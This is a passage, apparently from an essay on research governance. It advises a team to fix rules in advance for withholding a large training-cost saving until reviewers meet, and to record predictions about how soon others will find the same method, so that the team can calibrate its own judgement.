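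The best time to write these rules is before the project has any results, because a team that has just halved the cost of training will find it harder to be impartial. In this example, the rules could require the team to keep any saving above 5% within the team until the reviewers have met, and to stop work if the lab weakens its conditions. They should also specify who can change them, and require someone outside the team to agree to any change.

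The team should also record its predictions, including how soon it expects others to find the saving. If a company announces the same method after three months when the team predicted a year, the team will know that it overestimated how much difference its own work made. After several projects, its members will have a better idea of how large their errors usually are, and therefore how far to trust their own judgement over the rule of thumb.
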